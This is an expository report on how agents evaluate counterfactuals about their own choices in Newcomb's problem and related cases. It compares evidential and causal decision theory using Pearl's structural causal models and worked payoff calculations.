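# How agents represent counterfactuals about their own decision procedure when a predictor depends on it

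## Newcomb's problem and Pearl's three-step method

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. To compare its options, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of them. Its claims about the acts it doesn't take are counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that is false. Counterfactuals become hard to interpret when a fixed rule determines the agent's choice, because the rule excludes every act but one. They are harder still to interpret when someone has studied the rule, predicted the choice and already acted on the prediction. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented around 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

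In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this but cannot see the forecast. This version follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Nozick wrote only that the forecast would "almost certainly" be correct, while the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) set the predictor's accuracy at 99%.

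A is the act (1 for one box, 2 for both), P is the prediction, coded the same way, and W is the winnings.

| | P = 1 (million in the box) | P = 2 (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 (one box) | W = $1,000,000 | W = $0 |
| A = 2 (both boxes) | W = $1,001,000 | W = $1,000 |

### Two arguments and two theories

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses. An agent that takes one box then has a 99% chance of finding the million, and an agent that takes both has a 1% chance. Weighting each payoff by its probability given the act yields:

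E[W | A = 1] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E[W | A = 2] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One box wins by a wide margin, and it would win with a far worse predictor. Call the accuracy q. One box has the higher expectation when

1,000,000q > 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q

which simplifies to 2,000,000q > 1,001,000, or q > 0.5005. A predictor that is right 50.05% of the time leaves the agent indifferent, and anything better favours one box. (This takes the agent to value money in proportion to its amount.)

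The case for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice can't change whether the opaque box contains the million. If it does, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if not, $1,000 instead of nothing. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000, which is higher for every value of p. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever was inside, so the agent can follow that advice without hearing it.

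Defenders of taking one box answer that people who do so leave with a million, while those who take both leave with a thousand. The reply in the same textbook is that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but flying business class is not what made them rich.

Each argument has a general theory behind it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that is the best news about the outcome, with outcomes weighted by their probability given the act, as in the first calculation. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed a way to calculate these effects in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, which was to replace the probability of a state given the act with the probability of the conditional "if the agent did this, that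 state would hold". Since the act does not cause the prediction, the probability of "if the agent took both boxes, the predictor would have expected one" equals the probability that the predictor expected one, which gives the second calculation.

The two theories differ only when an act is correlated with something it does not cause. In the textbook chapter *Intervention*, the correlation in Newcomb's problem comes from the agent's character, which affects both the choice and the prediction. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

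Much of the disagreement is over what "if the agent took both boxes" means. Such clauses have at least two readings in English, and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, opens *Structural counterfactuals* (2013) with the usual pair of examples. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, but few people accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." The first keeps Kennedy's death as a known fact and adds the supposition that Oswald wasn't the killer. The second goes back to before the shooting, supposes that Oswald doesn't shoot, and leaves open whether Kennedy dies. Pearl developed a way to calculate what follows under the second reading.

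### The three steps

The calculation needs a structural causal model. In such a model, background variables take their values from outside the model. Every other variable has one equation, which sets its value from the values of its direct causes, and the function in that equation is the variable's mechanism. The equations run only from cause to effect. For example, a barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, but turning the needle by hand does not change the pressure. Once the background variables have values, the equations determine all the others. A modeller who is unsure of the background values assigns probabilities to them, and the equations then give probabilities for the other variables.

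An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations unchanged. It can change variables downstream of X but not those upstream.

Course slides by Assaad, Devijver and Gaussier give an example small enough to work through in full. Let D be 1 if a person gets a dog and 0 if not, and let H be 1 if the person is happy and 0 if not. A background variable B is 1 for dog people, who are happy with a dog and unhappy without one, and 0 for people who are the reverse. So H = B when D = 1, and H = 1 − B when D = 0. We can add a second background variable, C, for whatever leads someone to get a dog, with D = C. Suppose a person has no dog and is unhappy. Would this person have been happy with one?

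1. *Abduction* infers the background from the evidence. With D = 0 the equation reads H = 1 − B, and H is 0, so B = 1. This is a dog person. C must be 0.
2. *Action* makes the intervention. The equation D = C goes, and D = 1 replaces it.
3. *Prediction* computes the result in the altered model, with B still at 1. The equation for H now reads H = B, so H = 1. The person would have been happy.

The evidence includes D = 0, which contradicts the supposition D = 1. The method avoids this contradiction because it uses the evidence only in the first step, and the second step removes the equation that would make D equal 0 again. Pearl notes that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to his definition in 1966, but could not remove the contradiction because they had no operation for deleting an equation.

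Forecasting the effect of an intervention is a different task, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 people are dog people, and that 40 of the 100 own dogs. If 36 of those owners are dog people, then someone who learns only that a stranger owns a dog should infer a 90% chance that the stranger is happy. If a city gave everybody a dog, 50% would be happy, since half the population are dog people. This forecast, Pr(H = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.5, skips the first step because there is no particular case to learn from. For the unhappy person without a dog, the probability of being happy with one is 100%. If the evidence were only that the person has no dog, abduction would leave B uncertain, and the probability would be 14 in 60, or about 23%.

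EDT uses the first kind of number and CDT the second. Pearl sides with CDT and says in a footnote that EDT need not be considered. He also notes that a randomised experiment can in principle test a forecast, but a counterfactual about one patient may be impossible to test with any experiment, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

A counterfactual therefore requires a more detailed model than a forecast does. *What is a counterfactual*, an online introduction, explains that one has to know whether a replay of the game gets "the same" die roll or a fresh one. The post *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* gives an example with two yes/no variables, X and Y, that agree 75% of the time. If both are 0, what would Y have been if X had been 1? The answer depends on what produces the 75%. If a single biased coin decides whether Y copies X or reverses it, the coin must have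 come up "copy", so Y would certainly have been 1. If there are two coins, one for use when X is 0 and another for when X is 1, the first carries no information about the second, so Y would have been 1 with probability 75%. No experiment on X could tell these two models apart. The post's remedy is to move all the chance into background variables, so the modeller has to specify the coins. The same question arises when a predictor that errs 1% of the time makes an error, since the model must specify whether it would still have erred if the agent had chosen otherwise.

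Some theorists prefer not to base counterfactuals on interventions. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) treats the two as independent concepts and defines counterfactuals through probabilities over several worlds at once. But Pearl's version has an advantage for agents whose choices are predicted, because it represents the agent's way of deciding as a mechanism, which a predictor could examine.

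### An agent as a function

An agent's act is a variable like any other, so it has a mechanism. This mechanism is the decision rule, F, which maps what the agent observes, o, to the act it takes: A = F(o). Modelling the agent as deterministic means that the same observation always leads to the same act. The agent can still randomise, which is the best policy in many games. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) counts "toss a coin" as one more option, so the rule that selects the coin toss is deterministic and the chance comes in afterwards. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, identifies an agent with one complete setting of the background variables, which determines both its act and its winnings.

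Suppose F outputs 1 in Newcomb's problem and the agent knows this about itself. To work out what it would win by taking both boxes, EDT needs the expectation of W given A = 2. Calculating this means dividing by Pr(A = 2), which is zero, so the expectation is undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes this point for deterministic environments in general. The problem also arises without a predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gets the same division by zero from an agent that only has to choose between $5 and $10 and already knows which it will take.

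One response is to deny that the agent can be certain of its decision in advance. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) requires a strictly positive probability for every possible decision, on the grounds that even someone who has just inspected a decision-maker cannot rule out a slight change before the decision. The philosopher Isaac Levi held instead that an agent has no probabilities for its own acts while deliberating. James Joyce disagreed, but added that CDT does not need such probabilities.

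If an act has even a tiny probability, the formula returns a number, but that number may be wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent that is almost certain to take a poor option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike it. Conditioning on the best option therefore means assuming that cosmic rays have struck the agent, so the calculation counts the rays' other effects as if the act had caused them. The estimate reflects what could make this agent take the option, rather than what taking it would achieve, which is what the agent wanted to know.

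Pearl's intervention avoids both problems. Replacing A = F(o) with A = 2 does not require a probability for A = 2 or involve cosmic rays. However, in the altered model, the agent's rule still gives 1 while its act is 2. This mismatch would be harmless in the dog example, because nothing else depends on how the person decided. If a predictor has read F, the prediction depends on the rule, so "what if the agent had acted otherwise?" is ambiguous unless we specify whether the rule changes along with the act. Some models give the rule its own variable, called a mechanism variable, to express this difference.

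### Three tests

Newcomb's problem has many variants, and a method that handles one may fail on another. The three tests below for comparing them were devised for this report, though the second restates a known property of structural models.

*Every supposition about the agent yields exactly one outcome.* For each setting of the background variables and each supposed act or rule, the altered equations should have one solution. If the background is uncertain, the result should be one probability distribution. Division by zero fails this test. So does a set of equations with no solution or several, which can happen when variables depend on each other in a loop. A model without loops passes automatically.

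Under the consistency property, supposing what is actually true returns the actual outcome. If V₁ already has the value v₁, then setting it to v₁ leaves V₂ unchanged. In Sjölander's notation, where ε is the setting of the background variables, V₁(ε) = v₁ implies V₂(v₁, ε) = V₂(ε). For the unhappy person without a dog, supposing that there is no dog correctly returns that the person is unhappy. The property follows from composition, one of the two axioms that Galles and Pearl (1998), in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, proved sound and complete for models without feedback. If an agent takes one box and finds the million, but its method for evaluating "suppose I take one box" returns some other sum, then the method has changed something besides the act.

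*The model includes the procedure that does the evaluating.* In the dog example, someone outside the situation carries out the three steps. In Newcomb's problem, the agent carries them out on itself, and this is part of how F turns the observation into the act, the process that the predictor forecast. A model that treats A simply as a variable for someone to set can pass the first two tests without representing any of this.

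Sjölander's equations include a variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for the agent's own model of its situation, and they compute the act from these. He concedes a "touch of circularity" for EDT, because the act depends on an expectation given the act, which seems to presuppose that the act is already settled. He answers that the agent's model exists before the act and causes it, which puts the causes in the right order. But his definitions use only the expected winnings from the agent's model, and they do not require that model to include the reasoning that uses it.

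## The standard problem: changing the choice and keeping the prediction

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing that could differ from one case to the next, so its decision rule F comes down to a single value: take one box, or take both. Let T be the disposition that sets this value, with T = 1 for an agent disposed to take one box and T = 2 for an agent disposed to take both. The predictor makes its forecast by examining T, and misreads it 1% of the time. The equations are:

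A = T

P = T if N = 0, and the other value if N = 1

W = $1,000,000 if P = 1 (otherwise nothing), plus $1,000 if A = 2

T and N are independent background variables, and Pr(N = 1) = 0.01. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a model with this structure, with a "predisposition" in place of T, to show how a CDT agent sees the problem.

Suppose the agent has worked out that it takes one box. What would it win by taking both?

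1. *Abduction.* A is 1 and A = T, so T is 1. The act carries no information about N, which keeps its 1% chance of being 1.
2. *Action.* The equation A = T goes, and A = 2 replaces it. The equation for P stays as it was, and it refers to T.
3. *Prediction.* Since T is still 1, P is 1 unless the predictor misread T. The agent has a 99% chance of $1,001,000 and a 1% chance of $1,000.

The expected winnings from taking both boxes are 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. The agent expects $990,000 from taking one box, so taking both would bring it $1,000 more. For an agent that takes both boxes, abduction gives T = 2, and the same steps yield $11,000 for taking both and $10,000 for taking one. An agent that doesn't yet know its disposition, and assigns probability p to T = 1, expects $10,000 + $980,000p from one box and $1,000 more than that from both.

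The predictor is right about the actual act 99% of the time, but under do(A = 2) it is wrong in the 99% of cases where it forecast one box. It is right only when N = 1, that is, when it misread the agent's disposition and so happened to match an act that did not come from that disposition.

### Why the equations are consistent

In the supposed case, a predictor known to be 99% accurate can be wrong 99% of the time without contradiction, because "P equals A unless N = 1" is not one of the equations. It follows from two equations that are: P = T unless N = 1, and A = T. The intervention deletes A = T, so the conclusion no longer follows. The other equation still holds, just as it does in the actual case.

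*Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern 2016) gives an example with the same structure but no predictor. Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are more often tired. If Moriah colours her skin, she has no reason to expect fatigue, and nobody would say that she had broken a law connecting skin colour with tiredness. The correlation is due to the common cause, which played no part in changing her skin colour.

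The model therefore passes two of the three tests set out earlier. It contains no loops, so every supposition has exactly one outcome for each setting of T and N. Also, when T is 1, supposing A = 1 gives the actual prediction and winnings, whether or not the predictor made an error.

The model does less well on the requirement to include the agent's reasoning, because A = T leaves out how the agent decides. Suppose the agent compares the two sums above and chooses the option with the larger one. It will take both boxes, because it calculates that taking both is worth $991,000 and taking one is worth $990,000. But then T was 2 all along, and the agent was wrong to conclude that it takes one box. If it starts again from T = 2, it compares $10,000 with $11,000 and takes both boxes, which agrees with its premise. An agent that chooses by this calculation can therefore hold the model without contradiction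 only if it takes both boxes and expects $11,000. A one-boxer can accept the same equations but must choose in some other way.

One could also write P := A unless N = 1, where := means that the right-hand side causes the left. Intervening on the act then changes the prediction too, so CDT gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and recommends taking one.

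Records of earlier rounds can't be used to distinguish the two models, since both produce agents whose acts match the predictions 99% of the time. An experiment could distinguish them if a coin toss determined the agent's act after the predictor had made its prediction. If T causes both act and prediction, the prediction will match the forced act half the time, but if P := A, it will still match in 99% of rounds. Since the prediction has been made and the money is in place before the toss, a 99% match would mean that the coin toss had changed the past. Sjölander leaves out any arrow from act to prediction for this reason.

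### What an agent can learn from its own act

Abduction was useful because T was unknown and could be inferred from the act. An agent that knows its own rule, perhaps because it has read its own program, learns nothing from this step. If T = 1 is certain, then A = 1 is certain too, so observing A = 1 changes no probabilities, and N still has a 1% chance of being 1.

Pearl's method cannot represent uncertainty about an equation, so an agent that is unsure which rule it follows has to make the rule's identity a background variable, here T, and assign a probability to each of its values.

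Unlike the act, the contents of the box carry information about N. If the agent takes one box and finds it empty, N was 1 and P was 2, and taking both would have brought $1,000. If it finds the million, N was 0 and taking both would have brought $1,001,000. Once T and N are both settled, each supposition gives a single dollar amount, so the agent doesn't need to calculate an expectation. Sjölander proposes personal decision theory, which maximises this amount, the agent's own counterfactual winnings. An agent following it takes both boxes, because doing so adds $1,000 for every setting of the background variables.

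The 1% error might also be the agent's rather than the predictor's. Suppose the predictor reads T perfectly, but the agent's hand slips 1% of the time, making its act differ from its disposition. Then even an agent that knows its disposition can learn something from its act. If it knows that T = 1 and finds itself holding both boxes, it can infer that its hand slipped. The table gives the results of intervening on the act of an agent certain that T = 1. If half of all agents have each disposition, the three models give the same frequencies of acts and predictions.

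| Source of the 1% mismatch | Expected winnings, do(A = 1) | Expected winnings, do(A = 2) | Chance that the predictor is right under do(A = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor misreads T | $990,000 | $991,000 | 1% |
| Agent slips | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 0% |
| P := A, with errors | $990,000 | $11,000 | 99% |

CDT gives the same advice whether the error is in the prediction or in the agent's execution of its choice, but the location of the error affects whether the agent could ever carry out the intervention that the calculation describes.

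### The charge of impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares object to what CDT asks the agent to imagine. They describe Carl, a CDT agent who has faced a perfect predictor, taken both boxes and left with $1,000. When asked what he would have won by taking one box, Carl changes his act but keeps the prediction fixed, so he answers that he would have left with nothing. His answer implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. They argue that CDT breaks too many of the correlations between an act and its surroundings, so that Carl treats predictors as reliable about everything except his current decision.

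Carl can reply that he does well enough in Newcomb's problem given what is in the boxes. That reply is harder to make in the second case, a version of Death in Damascus. Death has perfectly predicted where each person will be and recorded it in his appointment book. He tells Carl in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Carl can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Death will be wherever Carl goes, so fleeing wastes $1,000. But when Carl expects to stay, he evaluates fleeing by imagining himself in Aleppo with Death still in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safe. When he expects to flee, Damascus looks safe. If he follows a procedure that James Joyce has defended, he settles at a 50.05% probability of staying, where the two options look equally good.

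Now someone offers Carl, for $1, a random coin that Death cannot predict. If he uses it to choose the city, he has a 50% chance of survival. Carl believes that he will certainly die without the coin, so it should be worth about $500,000 to him. But he turns it down, because he calculates as if Death's location were independent of his choice. That assumption already gives him at least an even chance of escape, so the coin seems to add nothing. Carl does badly by his own standards, and he can't blame a predictor that rewards irrational people.

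The impossibility of what Carl imagines explains less of this than the label suggests. The equations in which act and prediction both depend on T have a solution under do(A = 2), even if the predictor never misreads T. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that their own theory, FDT, has agents imagine things that cannot happen, since a function has only one output for a given input. They add that a deterministic CDT agent does the same when it compares its acts, because it can take only one of them. They object that Carl holds the prediction fixed and gives up its accuracy, whereas they would hold the accuracy fixed and let the prediction change.

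### When a decision counts as an intervention

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, diagnosed the dispute in a way that also replies to this charge. In their view, CDT and EDT can share the rule of maximising expected winnings given some event, but they differ over which event. An EDT agent conditions on the act A, while a CDT agent conditions on an action that brings A about. This action is an extra cause of A, which the model may leave out because it has no connection with T.

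If the predictor misreads T 1% of the time and T = 1 with probability p, then the probability of a full box given the act A = 2 is 1%, because the act implies that T = 2. Intervening to set A to 2 leaves the probability at its earlier value, 0.01 + 0.98p. An agent should take both boxes if it regards its decision as an intervention, and one box if it doesn't.

On this account, a predictor can be mistaken, provided that the agent's deciding is a cause of its act that the predictor never examined. Pearl holds that agents should always see themselves as intervening, and calls this common sense. Glymour and Meek hold that this depends on the agent's beliefs about the situation. Their view concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky and Soares, because once a predictor has modelled the agent's deliberation, the agent's deciding is no longer an unexamined cause that could make the prediction wrong.

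The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz presses this point in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. An intervention, in the technical sense, requires an error term on the act, meaning a cause of the act that is independent of the causes already in the model. Whether there is one depends on why the predictor is fallible. If the disposition fully determines the act and the predictor has imperfect access to the disposition, all the error comes from that imperfect access. The act then has no error term, so intervening on it is impossible. Schwarz argues that the agent still has a real choice, unless one thinks that choosing requires a freedom from prior causes that hardly anyone attributes to robots, even though robots face decisions too.

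An error term on the act would not be enough either. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles that sometimes make it take one box regardless of its disposition. The fluctuations are independent of T, so they qualify as interventions. But the agent does not control them, and it would be strange for it to evaluate its options by asking what to expect if its muscles twitched.

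The objection does not apply equally to the two ways of working with interventions that Stern distinguishes in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. One is to condition on an intervention event, as Glymour and Meek do. The other is to use Pearl's do-operator, which is a kind of supposition and not a conditional probability. The calculation that gave $991,000 uses the do-operator. It replaces an equation, and is valid whether or not anything in the world could have replaced that equation, so the objection does not change the result. But if the agent's own choices never come about in the way the calculation supposes, the agent lacks a reason to be guided by that result.

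### Agents who cannot intervene, or do not know

Stern asks when an agent should think of itself as intervening. He begins with a predictor that is right in every possible case, not merely in every case so far. An outside influence on the act would make it possible for the act to differ from the prediction, so there can't be any such influence. The agent therefore cannot intervene, and Stern recommends following EDT and taking one box. He says the same about a predictor that is right 95% of the time if its errors are pure chance with no further cause. The agent then expects $950,000 from taking one box and $51,000 from taking both.

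An agent may be unable to intervene on its choice even when the predictor is imperfect and its errors have a cause. In one of Stern's examples, the predictor is right 95% of the time and goes wrong only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent has no control over the weather, so its decision can't make the predictor fail. In the model with T, the variable N plays the same role as the air pressure. By Stern's reasoning, the agent should therefore take one box in that model, with expected winnings of $990,000 against $11,000 for taking both, although replacing the equation for A makes taking both look better by $1,000.

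Some decision theorists would say that such an agent has nothing left to decide, since the prediction has already settled what it will do. Stern, following Michael Dummett, answers that the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, and by deciding it rules out one of the possibilities. On Stern's view, people are always in this position, even without predictors, because it is already either true or false that someone will do a given thing in five minutes.

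An agent often won't know whether it is intervening. The obvious rule is to average the expected values given by CDT and EDT, weighting CDT's by c, the agent's confidence that it is intervening, and EDT's by 1 − c. If the predictor is 95% accurate, c is 0.5 and the initial probability that the box is full is p, taking one box has an expected value of $500,000p + $475,000 and taking both has an expected value of $500,000p + $26,000. With the same predictor, the agent should take both only if c exceeds 899/900, or about 99.9%.

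Stern develops this rule but rejects it because it ignores the different ways an agent can fail to intervene. Moriah might suspect that her wish for yellowish skin comes from a weird obsession with Halloween, which also gets children ostracised at school. She would then be unsure whether she is intervening, so she should take the risk of ostracism into account. But if she used the average, she would also worry about fatigue, since people with yellowish skin are more often tired, even though she knows that her iron levels don't influence what she intends to wear.

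His own rule, published in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), applies to the intention behind the act. Let K stand for a causal hypothesis, which consists of a causal graph together with the chances of its variables. The value of an option x is then

U(x) = Σ Pr(K) × V(intending x, K)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses the agent takes seriously, and V is the value it expects if it intends x and K is true. Moriah has hypotheses on which an obsession influences her intention and none on which iron deficiency does, so fatigue drops out.

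One of Stern's examples applies this to a predictor. Of 100 people facing Newcomb's problem, ten have a kind of free will that makes their choices impossible to predict, and none of the ten knows it. The predictor is always right about the other 90 and right half the time about these ten. Each person should therefore be 90% confident that the prediction matches their intention and 10% confident that the two are unconnected. Taking one box is better by $999,000 in the first case and worse by $1,000 in the second. Weighted by these probabilities, taking one box is better by $899,000.

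Stern acknowledges a drawback of the rule. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both the urge to smoke and lung cancer. Almost all philosophers who have discussed this case agree that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. But under Stern's rule, a person who suspects that the gene influences their intention has some reason to abstain.

### Evidence that interventions do not remove

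Weighing the hypotheses separately is meant to solve another problem, which arises even for an agent that is sure it can intervene. In Schwarz's example, an agent thinks two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, it has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of cancer, and under the second, both chances are 10%. The two events are independent under each hypothesis, but intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 50% to 90%. The probability of cancer given the intervention is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, up from 50%. Conditioning on an intervention, as Glymour and Meek propose, would therefore make this agent avoid smoking even though smoking does not cause cancer in the example.

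The agent may also have information about how things will turn out. Hitchcock (2016) extended the interventionist approach to such cases, which involve crystal balls and time travellers. According to Stern, Hitchcock's agent should intervene in the model first and then condition on what it has foreseen, whereas Pearl's three steps use the evidence before the intervention. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle says that the agent's lungs will blacken. If the agent conditions on this before intervening, it learns only what will happen by default, and abstaining still seems to protect it. If it conditions afterwards, it learns that its lungs will blacken whatever it does, so it may as well smoke.

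Stern gives a counterexample to this order, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. A crystal ball shows a man that his own door will be down tomorrow morning. If he now kicks it down himself, that explains what he saw, and the probability that the burglar will pick his house falls to 1 in 1,000. Hitchcock's method therefore gives him a reason to kick the door down, even though doing so has no influence on the burglar. Stern proposes that causal decision theorists also treat the foreseen fact as the result of an intervention, so that the fallen door is not evidence about its causes.

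Schwarz at first thought that CDT could do without interventions. The agent would treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as separate causal hypotheses, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under each. His follow-up, *IDT again*, reports that Stern changed his mind. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the box is full, the contents no longer depend on the prediction, but the graph still has an arrow from the prediction to the contents. The standard rules for causal models exclude arrows that represent no dependence. With a single hypothesis for the whole problem, two-boxing again requires the decision to be an error term. Schwarz now thinks that it "can hardly be" one, because the agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever it decides.

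## A bet on the past or on the laws of nature

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can suppose without contradiction that it does something the predictor did not predict. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed replaces the predictor with the distant past and the laws of nature, which together determine what the agent does. If the agent holds both fixed and supposes that it acts differently, it is supposing something impossible.

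*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) presents Ahmed's Betting on the Past as a choice between two bets, a and b, on the same proposition. The proposition is that the universe was in a certain fully specified state at some time long ago and that a certain set of deterministic laws holds without exception. The agent knows that it is bound to take bet a if the proposition is true and bet b if it is false, but it doesn't know whether the proposition is true.

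| | H = 1 and L = 1 | H = 0 or L = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | wins $2 | loses $10 |
| Bet b | wins $10 | loses $1 |

(Sandgren and Williamson's own table shows the $1 as a gain, although their text makes it a cost. The verdicts are the same either way.)

The agent can't influence the past or the laws, so CDT treats the column as settled. If p is the probability of the left-hand column, bet a is worth 12p − 10 dollars and bet b is worth 11p − 1 dollars. Bet b is better by 9 − p dollars, which is at least $8 for any p. But an agent who takes bet b is in the right-hand column and loses $1, while an agent who takes bet a is in the left-hand column and wins $2. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed concludes that CDT is refuted, because it prefers a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win.

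A CDT agent that has lost its dollar could reply, as two-boxers do, that the other option would have left it worse off, since bet a would have cost it $10. In Newcomb's problem that worse outcome could have happened, but here the agent knows that nobody could take bet a and lose $10 unless the past or the laws of nature were different.

### A contradiction that survives the intervention

A structural model of the case has H and L as background variables. The equation for the act A sets it to a if H and L are both 1, and to b otherwise. The table determines the winnings W. Suppose the agent takes bet a and asks what it would have won with bet b. Abduction gives H = 1 and L = 1, the intervention replaces the equation for A with A = b, and the altered model gives W = $10. The model has no loops, so this result is unique.

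No possible history contains that result. L = 1 means that the laws hold without exception, and together with H = 1 it entails A = a. In the dog example, deleting an equation removed the conflict between the evidence and the supposition. Here the conflict remains, because the deleted equation only repeated what H = 1 and L = 1 already entail. Intervening on the act makes an exception to the way the laws bring acts about, and L = 1 rules out exceptions.

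Causal modellers exclude such a model by requiring that every assignment of values to a model's variables be possible. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow 2021) takes this condition from James Woodward, who calls it independent fixability. The condition also applies where determinism isn't at issue. For example, anyone who plays poker plays cards, but playing poker doesn't cause playing cards, and a model with a variable for each would wrongly show one causing the other. Of the eight ways to assign values to H, L and A, the one with H = 1, L = 1 and A = b is impossible, so the three variables can't all appear in one model, though any two of them can.

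The model of Newcomb's problem with a disposition T meets the condition, as long as T stands for a state the agent is in before it acts. If "disposed to take one box" meant "will take one box", then T = 1 and A = 2 would also contradict each other.

### The past, the laws, or neither

Suppose an agent in a deterministic world takes bet a. David Lewis held that if it had taken bet b instead, a law of nature would have been broken, in a small "miracle" shortly before the choice. Cian Dorr holds that the laws would still have held and the past would have been slightly different, all the way back to the initial conditions of the universe. Gallow shows that each view leads causal decision theory to recommend a bad bet.

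In both of Gallow's cases, bet a pays $10 if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false, while bet b pays $1 if it is true and $11 if it is false. The agent is certain that the proposition is true, so bet a seems the obvious choice. In the first case, the proposition is that no miracle ever happens. On Lewis's view, if the agent had taken the other bet, a miracle would have happened and the proposition would have been false. An agent that takes bet a therefore wins $10 but would have won $11 from bet b, and an agent that takes bet b wins $1 but would have won nothing from bet a. Either way, bet b comes out $1 better. In the second case, the proposition is that the universe began in certain initial conditions, and Dorr's view gives bet b the same advantage.

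Dorr's view does better with a bet on the laws alone. According to *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a discussion of Ahmed's book, combining Dorr's view with a counterfactual version of CDT yields the recommendations Ahmed wants. Ahmed objects that such a theory relies on non-causal dependence.

Elga (2022) argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that the problem arises for every "suppositional" theory and doesn't come from any particular account of counterfactuals. Such a theory adjusts the agent's probabilities on the supposition that the agent does x, then weights the payoffs by the adjusted probabilities Prₓ. EDT and standard versions of CDT both have this form but adjust the probabilities differently.

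Elga's agent is confident that L = 1 and faces two problems in which it can raise its hand (a) or not (b). H = 1 now means that the past was in one of the states that lead to a raised hand under the laws in L. So if L = 1, the agent raises its hand when H = 1 and keeps it down when H = 0.

In the bet on the laws, raising the hand pays k dollars if L = 1, and keeping it down pays k if L = 0. The agent is confident of the laws, so it seems the agent should raise its hand. The other problem is a Newcomb problem in which H serves as the prediction. Raising the hand pays m if H = 1 and nothing otherwise, and keeping it down pays t more in either case. A two-boxer keeps its hand down, however small t is compared with m.

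No single way of supposing an act can give both answers for all such payoffs:

1. Supposing a excludes the combination of L = 1 with H = 0. So Prₐ(L = 1) can't exceed Prₐ(H = 1).
2. Supposing b excludes the combination of L = 1 with H = 1. So Pr_b(H = 1) can't exceed Pr_b(L = 0).
3. To favour a in the bet on the laws, the agent needs Prₐ(L = 1) > Pr_b(L = 0). Putting the three inequalities together, Prₐ(H = 1) > Pr_b(H = 1).
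4. In the Newcomb problem, a is worth m × Prₐ(H = 1), and b is worth m × Pr_b(H = 1) + t. Because the first probability is larger, a is the better act once m is large enough compared with t.

For example, if L = 1 has a probability of 90% on either supposition, then H = 1 has a probability of at least 90% given a and at most 10% given b. If m is $1,000,000 and t is $1,000, one-boxing is better by at least $799,000.

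The model that combines H, L and A would give both desired answers. Intervening on A leaves the probabilities of H and L unchanged, so the agent affirms the laws in one problem and takes both boxes in the other. The model avoids Elga's result only because it gives nonzero probability to an impossible combination, H = 1, L = 1 and A = b. The same mistake makes bet b look attractive in Betting on the Past. Elga concludes that causal decision theorists must give up either one of the two answers or suppositional theories.

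### Which counterfactuals matter to a choice

Some causal decision theorists deny that these cases are decisions. In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, James Joyce argued that if each state of the world entails a single act, the agent is only finding out what it will do. He doesn't say this of every choice in a deterministic world. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can leave the laws of nature out of the description of the problem, but Ahmed's agent can't, because its winnings depend on them.

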